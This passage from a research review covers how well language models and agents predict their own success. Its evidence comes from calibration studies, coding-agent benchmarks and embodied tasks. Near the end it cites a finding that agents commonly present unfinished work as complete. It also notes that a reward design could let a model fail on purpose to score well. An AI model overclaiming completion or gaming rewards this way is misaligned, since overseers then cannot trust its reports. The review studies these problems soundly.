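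*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compares the Big Five, the standard set of broad personality traits, with a more fine-grained questionnaire. When models answered the finer questions and did the tasks in the same session, their answers predicted their behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions predict what people do. This link was roughly ten times as strong as the one for the Big Five. When the questions and tasks were in separate sessions, the link disappeared for sycophancy but hardly changed for honesty and an implicit-bias test.

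The sycophancy result fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models' descriptions of how they would react to pushback correlated only 0.03 with how they did react. Blandfort and Pawar collected the descriptions and the reactions in separate conversations. In a single conversation, a model that has just described itself as firm may stay firm, which would make the description look like self-knowledge.

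Asking a model about its internal state can also change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tracked four states, including happiness and focus, in eight open models over ten-turn conversations. They used internal probes to measure each state before and after asking the model to rate it from 0 to 9. The ratings matched the state after the question much more closely than the state before it. For happiness, a difference of one standard deviation in the probe's score after the question was associated with a difference of 0.33 standard deviations in the rating. For scores taken before the question, the corresponding figure was at most 0.11 for any of the four states.

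The rating question shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it by as much, so the effect did not depend on asking about feelings. The probe measures internal states rather than behaviour, but asking a model for a prediction could similarly change the behaviour being tested if both happen in the same conversation. To learn how a model behaves without being asked for a prediction, an evaluator should test it in a fresh conversation.

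## Testing transfer to new subjects and new formats

Training a model on records of its own results can improve its self-predictions, but the improvement may not extend to other kinds of questions. Suppose a developer trains a model to state its confidence in its answers to trivia questions as a number. The easiest test is to ask new trivia questions. A harder test is to ask about another subject, such as law, and still request a number. A third test keeps the trivia but changes the format, for example by asking which of two questions the model is more likely to answer correctly. An evaluator who changes subject and format together can't tell which change caused a failure. Long agent tasks differ further and need separate tests.

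The difference between new questions and a new subject is a matter of degree. A random split of a question set can leave near-copies of the training questions in the test set. Holding out whole topics, such as all the philosophy questions, is a stricter test of transfer.

### Why ranking can transfer when calibration does not

Calibration training teaches a model how often it is right at a given level of internal certainty, and that relationship can differ between subjects. Suppose half the questions in each subject produce a strong internal signal that the model knows the answer, and half produce a weak one. In trivia, the model is right on 90% of the strong-signal questions and 40% of the weak-signal ones. In law, the figures are 60% and 10%. Training on trivia teaches the model to state 0.9 and 0.4, and it may state the same numbers in law. If it does, its ECE is zero in trivia and 0.30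 in law. But its AUROC is 0.77 in both, because it is still more likely to get the strong-signal questions right.

Recalibrating on some graded answers from the new subject can correct the model's confidence scores, but it can't help if the internal signal carries little information about correctness in that subject.

### Training on trivia in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues trained their 52-billion-parameter model to predict P(IK), first on trivia alone and then on four tasks together: trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and Lambada, a story-completion test. They tested both versions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems that neither had trained on.

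| Test | Trivia training, AUROC | Trivia training, Brier score | Four-task training, AUROC | Four-task training, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Python | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained predictor ranked arithmetic problems better than it ranked trivia. This probably has more to do with arithmetic than with self-knowledge, since the predictor can judge a problem's difficulty from the size of its numbers. The predictor's probabilities were less useful than its ranking. They were mostly too low on unfamiliar tasks, and on Lambada they were low for nearly every question, which gave a Brier score far worse than that of a constant 0.5 forecast.

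Training on four tasks improved every score, but only the GSM8K scores still measure transfer, because the training now included the other tasks. AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.624 to 0.752. Calibration also improved, but the predictor went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The fall in the Brier score is harder to interpret, because most of the problems were ones the model failed and had rated itself unlikely to solve.

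P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article containing the answer. The predictor had been trained on questions without accompanying text, so it was not relying only on a record of which topics the model knew.

### Differences between subjects before training

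Some of the variation between subjects exists without any training. Cacioli measured how much information the token-probability confidence of four small open models gave about whether their answers were correct in six areas of trivia. The measure is I(correct; confidence)/H(correct), where H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct and I is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. A score of 0 means that confidence gives no information about correctness, and 1 means that it fully determines whether the answer is correct.

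| Area | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B base | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop culture | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.275 |
| Sports | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.269 | 0.127 |
| Arts and literature | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.324 | 0.191 |
| History and politics | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.297 | 0.143 |
| Geography | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| Science and technology | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.079 |

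Confidence was least informative in science and technology for all four models. All the questions came from the same trivia set, so a difference in question format is unlikely to explain this. Marking errors could be part of the reason. In a sample that people checked, about 18% of the answers the corrected marker had rejected were right. If such errors are more common in science, they would lower the scores there.

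How informative a model's stated confidence is varies between subjects too. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on six question sets. Before training, both models' AUROC was close to chance on the college-level exam questions of MMLU-Pro (0.52 and 0.51) and much higher on trivia (0.75 and 0.73). On medical questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.71 and Llama only 0.54, so one model's confidence may be informative on a subject where another's is not. These comparisons mix subject with format, because most MMLU-Pro questions offer ten options while the trivia questions need a short written answer.

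### Building confidence targets from repeated answers

Steyvers and colleagues then trained both models, using targets they derived from the models' own repeated answers. They sampled ten answers to each training question and calculated the sampling agreement s, the share that matched the most common answer. They then looked up a(s), the accuracy on all questions in the set with the same agreement, and added a small random number ε between −0.05 and 0.05:

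target confidence = a(s) + ε

On MMLU-Pro, for example, an agreement of 0.8 might correspond to an accuracy of only 0.35, so the target would lie between 0.30 and 0.40. The model learned to give its most common answer followed by this number. For the pairwise format, the researchers showed it two questions and trained it to choose the one with higher agreement.

They also tested what each part of the target contributed. When they trained GPT-4.1-mini on the sampling agreement s instead of the converted value a(s), its AUROC hardly changed, but its ECE was 0.27 higher on average. The ranking therefore came from sampling agreement and the calibration from the conversion. Because the conversion is specific to each question set, calibration is more fragile than ranking in a new subject.

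The random number increased the number of distinct confidence values the model gave on trivia from 12 to 81, with no measurable effect on AUROC or ECE. Variety may matter more in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the values it tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that without special preparation, Qwen3-8B produced fewer than 5.3 distinct values on average in eight attempts at a question. The model rarely gave wrong answers low confidence, so the training had few good examples to reward.

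### Gains in trained and new subjects

The next table gives results for models trained on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and trivia together. Each cell shows the score before and after training on stated numbers. The models did not train on the last three question sets.

| Questions | GPT-4.1-mini, AUROC | GPT-4.1-mini, ECE | Llama 3.1 70B, AUROC | Llama 3.1 70B, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52, 0.67 | 0.61, 0.04 | 0.51, 0.71 | 0.54, 0.06 |
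| GSM8K | 0.53, 0.77 | 0.75, 0.06 | 0.62, 0.84 | 0.66, 0.05 |
| Trivia | 0.75, 0.86 | 0.42, 0.08 | 0.73, 0.76 | 0.27, 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.67, 0.73 | 0.10, 0.18 | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.08, 0.18 |
| Medicine | 0.71, 0.75 | 0.23, 0.18 | 0.54, 0.71 | 0.27, 0.09 |
| Law | 0.58, 0.63 | 0.33, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.64 | 0.34, 0.08 |

AUROC rose on every set, but GPT-4.1-mini's average gain was smaller in the new subjects (0.05) than in the trained ones (0.17). Its accuracy stayed about the same, so the higher AUROCs do not come from better answers.

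The large falls in ECE should be interpreted more cautiously. Steyvers and colleagues had removed many of the questions on which all ten answers agreed. On GSM8K, this cut GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 46% to 23%, which inflated its ECE before training, much as Kale's selection of questions did. Training on sets with so many wrong answers probably also taught both models to state lower confidence everywhere, which reduces ECE in subjects where a model is overconfident. But ECE got worse on the two-option misconception questions, where both models were already right about 80% of the time and fairly well calibrated.

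A simple control would be to subtract a constant, chosen on the training subjects, from the untrained model's confidence. If the subtraction reproduces an improvement in ECE in a new subject, a general drop in confidence is enough to explain that improvement.

Narrower training transferred less well. Training GPT-4.1-mini on one of the three subjects raised its AUROC by an average of 0.16 on new questions in that subject and 0.05 in the other two. The larger model that Finlay and colleagues trained on mathematics fits this pattern, since its forecasts on trivia were nearly useless. Training GPT-4.1-mini on trivia also cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 21% to 6%, so an evaluator should check whether training has made the model's answers less accurate.

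### Moving between numbers and choices

Steyvers and colleagues tested each trained model in both formats. For stated numbers, the score is the AUROC. For pairwise choices, it is the share of pairs in which the model chose the question with the higher sampling agreement. Chance is 0.5 for both scores. The table shows how much each score changed with training, averaged over the three trained subjects and the three new ones.

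| Trained on | Tested on | GPT-4.1-mini, trained subjects | GPT-4.1-mini, new subjects | Llama, trained subjects | Llama, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Numbers | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.15 | +0.07 |
| Choices | Numbers | +0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Both | Numbers | +0.16 | +0.08 | +0.17 | +0.10 |
| Choices | Choices | +0.11 | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.13 |
| Numbers | Choices | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
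| Both | Choices | +0.11 | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.09 |

Training in one format had almost no effect in the other. The paper bases this conclusion mainly on the new subjects, where both subject and format had changed. On the trained subjects, where the format alone changed, the largest average gain was only 0.04. Similarly, training GPT-4o to predict its own responses did little to improve its performance on other tests of self-knowledge.

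The two formats differ in timing as well as in the form of the reply. The model stated a number after it answered, so the number was a judgment of whether that answer was correct. In the pairwise format, the model chose a question before answering either one, so its choice was closer to a forecast of success. This difference in what the model was judging may explain some of the failure to transfer.

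Training on both formats raised the AUROC of stated numbers in new subjects by a further 0.03 for each model. On pairwise choices in new subjects, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.06 higher than with training on choices alone, but Llama scored 0.03 lower. If the joint training simply pooled the two sets of examples, each model also had more training, which could account for some of the gains.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that models learn the two formats as separate routines, and that joint training encourages some overlap in their underlying representations. The results also fit a simpler account, in which a single signal exists from the start and each kind of training teaches the model to express it in one format. Training on numbers would then leave choices unchanged even though both depend on the same signal.

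*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) gives some support to the simpler account. Its analysis of internal states suggests that models already have a weak confidence signal before calibration training, and that training mainly changes how their later layers turn that signal into a stated number. Joint training cannot settle the question, because scores would rise whether the signal or its expression improved. A more direct test would take a model trained to state its confidence as a number and train a probe on its internal state as it chooses between two questions. If the probe identified the better question but the model did not choose it, the signal would be available but unused.

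### From yes-or-no reports to refusals

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked small open models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, asked "Do you know the answer to the following question?" Their training method makes many copies of a model with small random changes, scores each copy on both questions, and moves the model towards the copies that did best. A copy earns one point for a right answer and one for a yes or no that matches whether its answer was right. Without the point for right answers, a model could score well by failing on purpose and saying it did not know.

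Their main measure is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of correctly answered questions to which the model said yes, F is the same share for wrongly answered questions, and z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A model that says yes to 70% of the questions it gets right and 35% of those it gets wrong scores about 0.91. A model that says yes equally often in both cases scores zero. Training raised Qwen2.5 3B's d′ from 0.29 to 1.02.

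The researchers then tested a format that was not used in training. They asked the trivia questions and told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Their strictest measure counts a question only if the correctness of the original answer, the model's yes-or-no self-report, and its decision to answer or refuse all agree. Dividing that figure by the share of questions with a correct self-report shows how often the decision to answer or refuse agreed with a correct self-report. Each cell gives the figure before and after training.

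| Model | Yes replies | Yes or no matched the result | All three agreed | Refusals agreed with a correct self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54%, 38% | 53%, 69% | 31%, 46% | 59%, 67% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 18%, 51% | 63%, 70% | 29%, 60% | 46%, 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36%, 68% | 62%, 70% | 35%, 55% | 57%, 79% |

The increases in the last column suggest that the training carried over to refusals. But the two larger models also began saying yes much more often, which would bring their self-reports closer to a general tendency to answer. The 1.5B model said yes less often after training, and its figure rose least. Calculating d′ for the refusals would show how much of the improvement came from identifying the right questions.

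Transfer in the opposite direction failed. Park and colleagues trained a 1.5B base model with R-Tuning, an existing method that teaches models to refuse questions beyond their knowledge. The model's score on the method's own measure rose from 15% to 93%, but its d′ for yes-or-no reports fell from 0.44 to −0.24. Training for calibrated confidence did slightly better, cutting the 3B model's ECE from 0.73 to 0.02 and raising its d′ from 0.29 to 0.41.

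Changing the subject reduced the gains from yes-or-no training but did not remove them. The 3B model's d′ rose by 0.90 on another set of trivia-style questions and by 0.14 on school science. The researchers also taught the 1.5B model invented facts and then trained its self-reports on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, so the improvement can't come entirely from familiar names in the questions.

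### When a model reliably gives the same wrong answer

A model's confidence can transfer well between subjects and still fail to reflect an important class of errors. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* identifies such a class by comparing the accuracy and output consistency of a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency is 1 − H/log M, where M is the number of options and H is the entropy (spread) of the model's probabilities. It is 1 when the model always picks the same option and 0 when all options are equally likely.

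In a hypothetical example, a model answers three questions with four options each. On the first two, it gives one option a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. The favoured option is correct on the first question and wrong on the second. On the third, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the option with 0.4 is correct.

| Question | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
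| Reliably right | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Reliably wrong | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Unsure | 0.40 | 0.08 |

If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, confidence that tracks accuracy ranks that question last, while confidence that tracks consistency ties it for first, above a question the model has a fair chance of getting right. The targets that Steyvers and colleagues used have this problem because every question with the same sampling agreement gets the same target, apart from the random number. The repeated wrong answers in Meyer and colleagues' trivia experiment showed that such errors are not rare.

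The training targets in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* do distinguish the first two questions. The researchers trained ten small open models, each with an added probe, to predict their own accuracy before answering, and tested them on whole topics left out of training. On those topics, the models' stated confidence before training had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the probe's correlation was 0.73. Because the format also changed from a stated number to a probe, training may not account for the whole difference.

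The trained confidence followed accuracy closely only on questions similar to the training data. Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions and tested on new medical topics, including ophthalmology. Its confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and it was highly confident on many questions it reliably got wrong. In arithmetic, where the held-out problems were easy multiplications much like the training problems, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

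This difference does not come from arithmetic itself. Models trained on medical or general exam questions tracked consistency even when tested on arithmetic, and models trained on arithmetic switched to tracking consistency on the other subjects. During training, models began tracking consistency early. Except in arithmetic, they began tracking accuracy later, and only on the training questions.

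The final layers of a model encode the probabilities of its answers, so a probe there might just read consistency from the answer the model is about to give. The researchers therefore retrained the models with the probe halfway through the network. The overall correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55. Confidence still followed consistency on medical and exam questions. In arithmetic, confidence had followed accuracy more closely than consistency, but this difference almost disappeared.

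They suggest that consistency generalises because a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, with no internal difference between the two. On familiar topics, a model can also learn how often it is right, much as an outside observer could. They did not test whether other models could predict its consistency equally well, so its ability to track its own consistency is not yet evidence that it has information about itself that other models lack.

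The tendency of a model's confidence to track its consistency also helps explain why calibration transfers poorly. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time to each of 100 questions in a familiar subject and is right on 90 of them. A stated confidence of 0.9 on each question is then well calibrated. In a subject full of common misconceptions, the model might be just as consistent but right on only 60 out of 100, and 0.9 would be far too high. Because it states the same confidence on every question, its confidence wouldn't identify the wrong answers in either subject.

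An evaluator can check for this problem by calculating the AUROC only on questions that the model answers the same way every time. If the result is near 0.5, the evaluator cannot use the model's confidence to tell its consistent errors from its correct answers, even if the AUROC on the full set is high.

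## Testing self-prediction by agents on long tasks

A coding agent may read dozens of files, run commands and edit code before it submits anything. Even if it judges single steps fairly well, it may be far off about the whole task, because small errors in its confidence about each step can add up. If a task takes 50 steps and any mistake makes the agent fail, an agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right will succeed 61% of the time, while one with a 98% chance will succeed only 36% of the time. Real agents can notice and undo mistakes, so their chances can't be calculated this simply.

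The evaluator can also ask the agent for an estimate at any point in the run, based on everything it has seen so far. If an agent solves 30% of its tasks, perfectly calibrated estimates will average 0.30 at every point from before the run to its end. As the agent sees more evidence, its estimates should rise for runs that will succeed and fall for the others, so AUROC should improve while the average stays the same. A drifting average means the estimates were miscalibrated at some stage, and a falling AUROC means the agent is making poor use of what it has learned.

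### Asking before, during and after a run

Before the run, the evaluator shows the agent the task and asks it to predict its result. The agent can read the files but can't run or change anything, so it can't test a solution before predicting. After the run, the evaluator asks again before the agent sees any test results.

Researchers can ask for predictions during the run in two ways. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent, in the same conversation, after every tool call (each command or script it ran). Kaddour and colleagues had a separate instance of the same model read the working agent's record at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. A separate instance can't disturb the run, but these percentages can't be known until the run has ended, so this schedule would not work for live monitoring.

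Scoring steps from all runs together can make uninformative estimates look useful. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state its confidence at each step of text-based household tasks, text adventures and online shopping. Its confidence had AUROCs of 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. A predictor using only the step number and output length scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, probably because failing runs tend to go on longer. Barkan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing estimates made at the same step of different tasks. If an agent finished early, they carried its last estimate forward.

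Comparing several attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty, as does comparing repeated answers to one question. Hathidara's trained agent could often predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task.

### Single coding steps and long coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues first asked models to predict their success on 1,140 single-step Python problems, taken from the benchmark that also supplied their contracts. The prompt warned that failing after a confident forecast would be "a very costly mistake", but every model still predicted more successes than it achieved. Most models had an AUROC above chance. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as the models became more capable, and AUROC appeared to rise, though most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and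 GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

For long tasks, the researchers used 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a reported issue in a real codebase. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls. The researchers tested ten model entries, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as separate entries.

All ten were overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as the tasks went on. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model at the tasks, became substantially less overconfident. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call for four entries, all from OpenAI.

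The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value. At first, their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which distinguished these from tasks they would fail. But their confidence on the tasks they would fail also rose gradually, until it was similar for both groups again. Several Sonnet models recovered some of the lost AUROC when the researchers asked them to reflect on their finished work.

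The improvement across Claude models on single steps is compatible with the growing overconfidence on long tasks, because a newer model can start with a lower, more accurate forecast and still become overconfident as it works. In the single-step experiment, the tasks were shorter, and the models also made their forecasts with reasoning turned off and before starting any work. An evaluator therefore can't use good single-step forecasts as evidence that a model will recognise when a run is failing.

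Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models were no better than other models on the long tasks, and sometimes worse, in both overconfidence and AUROC, contrary to the researchers' expectations. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) similarly reports that reasoning had almost no effect on the gap between agents' predicted and actual scores on long, specialised tasks. On short questions, by contrast, reasoning made DeepSeek-R1's stated confidence much more informative. One possible reason is that an agent without a separate reasoning stage can still write out its thoughts between tool calls.

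### Estimates by a separate instance of the same model

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. The three models were GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The separate instance that made the estimates could read files but not run code. For the review after the run, it received the task, the patch and the modified codebase.

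Each cell gives the mean estimate followed by the AUROC. Some of the means are the published overconfidence plus the success rate.

| When the estimate was made | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 0.70, 0.62 | 0.99, 0.53 | 0.64, 0.64 |
| 25% of the way through | 0.67, 0.53 | 0.87, 0.49 | 0.58, 0.62 |
| 50% of the way through | 0.63, 0.51 | 0.80, 0.64 | 0.37, 0.52 |
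| 75% of the way through | 0.47, 0.53 | 0.67, 0.64 | 0.17, 0.52 |
| After the run | 0.73, 0.58 | 0.77, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.55 |
| Actual success rate | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The reviews after the run overestimated success by 34 to 55 percentage points. For all three models, forecasts made before the run separated successes from failures slightly better than these reviews did, although the reviewers had more information. But the 95% intervals overlap heavily. Claude's are 0.49 to 0.78 for the forecasts and 0.42 to 0.67 for the reviews. The same pattern in three models is suggestive, but all three worked on the same 100 tasks, so these aren't three independent tests.

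One task was to add a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the run, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the agent would need to know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software qutebrowser is built on. After seeing the patch, the reviewer described its logic as sound and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues think a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. This example illustrates their explanation but can't show how often it applies.

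The estimates made during the run are harder to explain. Claude's average estimate fell from 0.64 before the run to 0.17 near the end, then jumped to 0.61 once the patch was finished. A calibrated average would have stayed at 0.27 throughout. The decline also did not help identify failures, since Claude's confidence fell slightly more on runs that succeeded (by 0.46) than on runs that failed (by 0.38). The estimating instance may have been judging the unfinished work instead of predicting how the run would end.

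The Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested became more confident during their runs, while the Opus 4.5 model that Kaddour and colleagues tested became less confident. The two studies used different models and tasks, and only the Sonnet models were assessing their own work in progress.

A model's role does affect how it rates finished code. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote a patch for a SWE-bench issue in one step and rated its correctness. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 when the patch appeared in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated it in the next turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 when the model rated it in the same reply. The ratings rose mainly for incorrect patches. Merely telling a model that it had written the patch did not produce the effect. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers worked in new conversations, so the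 agents that wrote the patches might have been even more overconfident.

Favouritism towards their own patches doesn't explain the reviewers' overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. GPT solved more tasks in the main experiment, so both reviewers may have been responding partly to the quality of the patches.

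### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a review prompt that told the model to look for edge cases, failure modes and gaps before giving its estimate. One failed patch added a field to a list in the software behind the book catalogue Open Library. With the ordinary prompt, the model gave the patch an 85% chance of success because it resembled existing code. With the bug-finding prompt, the model identified that a later function would still leave the field out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

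The prompt lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. But the original estimates were too high, so lowering them would have reduced ECE whether or not the reviewers found real bugs.

For each patch, the evaluator subtracts the bug-finding estimate from the ordinary one, then averages the drop separately for patches that worked and patches that failed. Equal average drops mean the prompt has only lowered confidence, while a larger drop for failed patches means it has added information.

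| Model | Drop on patches that worked | Drop on patches that failed | AUROC, ordinary and bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.58, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.55, 0.64 |

For GPT, the prompt only lowered confidence. Recalibrating its ordinary estimates gave a far better ECE (0.01) than the prompt did, but a constant estimate of 0.35 would have too. The prompt may have added information for Gemini and Claude, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09). Even with the prompt, all three models had worse Brier scores than a constant estimate of 50% would have had.

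The same check would be useful for the method proposed in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026). A model splits the claim that an agent succeeded into smaller claims, such as "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". It estimates the probability of each from the agent's record, and the method multiplies the estimates. On three sets of agent tasks, this gave better ECE and Brier scores than asking for a single estimate. However, multiplying lowers confidence automatically, since five claims at 0.9 give 0.59. The models also assessed other agents rather than themselves, so this is evidence about reviewing in general rather than self-prediction.

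### Models that are wrong together

Asking several models may not help a developer catch overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues counted a forecast above 50% as a prediction of success. By that measure, the three models made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

This agreement mostly reflects the models' shared optimism. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, so it predicted success on practically every task, and the three models agreed whenever GPT and Claude also predicted success. That much agreement would arise by chance if GPT and Claude each predicted success on about 93% of tasks. Gemini solved only 22 of the 100 tasks, so all three models could have been right to predict success on at most 22.

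With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct. Correct agreements rose from about 11 tasks to about 17, while wrong ones fell from about 76 to about 27, so the main benefit was fewer wrong agreements. The timing also differed, because the models made the forecasts before any code existed and the bug-finding estimates after seeing a patch.

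### Newer models and tasks other than coding

Models from late 2026 are still overconfident. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The tasks ranged from speeding up databases to designing an aircraft. The agents could test their work on some cases, but hidden cases determined the final score. On the scoring scale, 0% was the starting solution and 100% was an estimate of the best achievable result.

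After each run, the researchers asked the model to use the run's log to forecast its hidden score. All 14 models forecast too high, by an average of 21 points. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the score 80% of the time, but only 55% did.

The models were much better at ranking their own attempts. Each model tried every task eight times, and choosing the attempt with the highest forecast achieved 41% of the possible gain over a random choice. The attempts compared were at the same task, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the result.

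The models' main mistake was to expect hidden cases to resemble the ones they had tested. On the tasks where the researchers could compare them, scores were 18 points higher on visible cases than on hidden ones, but the models expected a gap of only 5.5 points. In half the runs, the model mentioned a risk that its work might not generalise, yet its forecasts in those runs were just as inflated as in the rest. In a separate test on two tasks, agents given an extra hour and told to check each change against the visible cases scored no better on the hidden cases than agents given only the extra hour. More checking may not help an agent if the checks don't cover the conditions that cause failure.

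Agents also overestimate their success at physical tasks. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks in simulated indoor spaces, such as finding and eating bread. In about half the runs, the simulator interfered at least once, for example by making the agent drop an object. Each agent predicted which parts of the task it would complete, rated its confidence in that prediction, and reported after the run which parts it had completed.

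Before starting, the agents expected to complete nearly everything. All eight models' reports after the run were more accurate, but still too optimistic. The agents changed their predictions from one report to the next only 12.5% of the time. In one run, the bread fell to the floor, and the agent concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread. When the agents wrongly reported progress like this and kept the same prediction, their confidence in it usually rose.

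*AgentTime* (2026) asked three agents to forecast how long their own runs would take, and most forecasts were pessimistic, predicting longer runs than actually occurred. The agents' estimates after the run were close when they could still see time cues in the session that revealed its length. Without those cues, the typical error was two to five times as large.

### Why a review helps on some tasks and not others

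On short questions, judgments made after answering usually ranked answers better than forecasts did. Results for agents are more mixed.

| Study | Task | Model making the estimate | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | Coding | The working agent | Significant rise from first tool call to end in four of ten entries |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Coding | A separate instance | Fall of 0.02 to 0.09 from before the run to after it |
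| Yang and colleagues | Simulated indoor tasks | The working agent | From 0.78 to 0.80 on average, with a rise in five of eight models |
| Li and colleagues | Web research | The working agent | From 0.60 or less halfway through to 0.85 at the end |
| Li and colleagues | Command-line tasks | The working agent | From 0.66–0.78 halfway through to 0.79–0.87 at the end |

Yang and colleagues' AUROC measures whether confidence separates correct predictions from incorrect ones, so an agent improves its score by confidently and correctly predicting that it will fail. The other figures measure whether confidence separates successful runs from failed ones.

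The last two rows come from *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested open models and asked for a confidence rating at every step. The paper attributes the late improvement in web research to changes of direction. When an agent abandons a line of search, its confidence in that line is no longer very informative about the final answer. On one set of questions, 87% of runs included such a change. Before the last change, confidence was only weakly related to the outcome, and it became more informative afterwards. But the steps after the last change are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has more evidence, so this doesn't prove that changing direction caused the improvement. The command-line tasks fit the explanation, since agents changed direction less often there and their confidence was more informative halfway through.

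These results rule out some simple explanations for Kaddour and colleagues' finding that final judgments were worse than earlier estimates. Length alone doesn't explain it, because final judgments were better than earlier ones on the web-research tasks, where some runs took up to 80 steps. Working with code doesn't explain it either, because final judgments were also better on the command-line tasks.

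The reviewers' limited evidence is a more promising explanation. They could not run the code and did not see the record of the run, while Li and colleagues' agents had seen the result of every command. A patch may look right whether or not it works, so seeing it can make a reviewer more confident without giving them much information about whether it works. But limited evidence can't explain why the Sonnet models, which had seen all their own results, became worse at distinguishing successes from failures late in their runs.

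Agents may also report success out of habit. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents commonly present unfinished work as complete, and suggests that training may reward the appearance of completion. Such a habit could raise an agent's estimate of its success when it judges its own finished work. It is a weaker explanation for why Kaddour and colleagues' reviewer agents were far too confident, since they had no work of their own to report.

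Chance is also a possible explanation, because each of Kaddour and colleagues' AUROCs is based on only 22 to 35 successes. A better test would use more finished patches and give separate instances of the same model different evidence: the patch alone, the patch with the record of the run, or the patch with permission to run the code. If AUROC rose above that of the forecasts only when reviewers had the record or could run the code, missing evidence would be the likely cause. If it stayed low in every condition, the cause would be how the models judge finished work.
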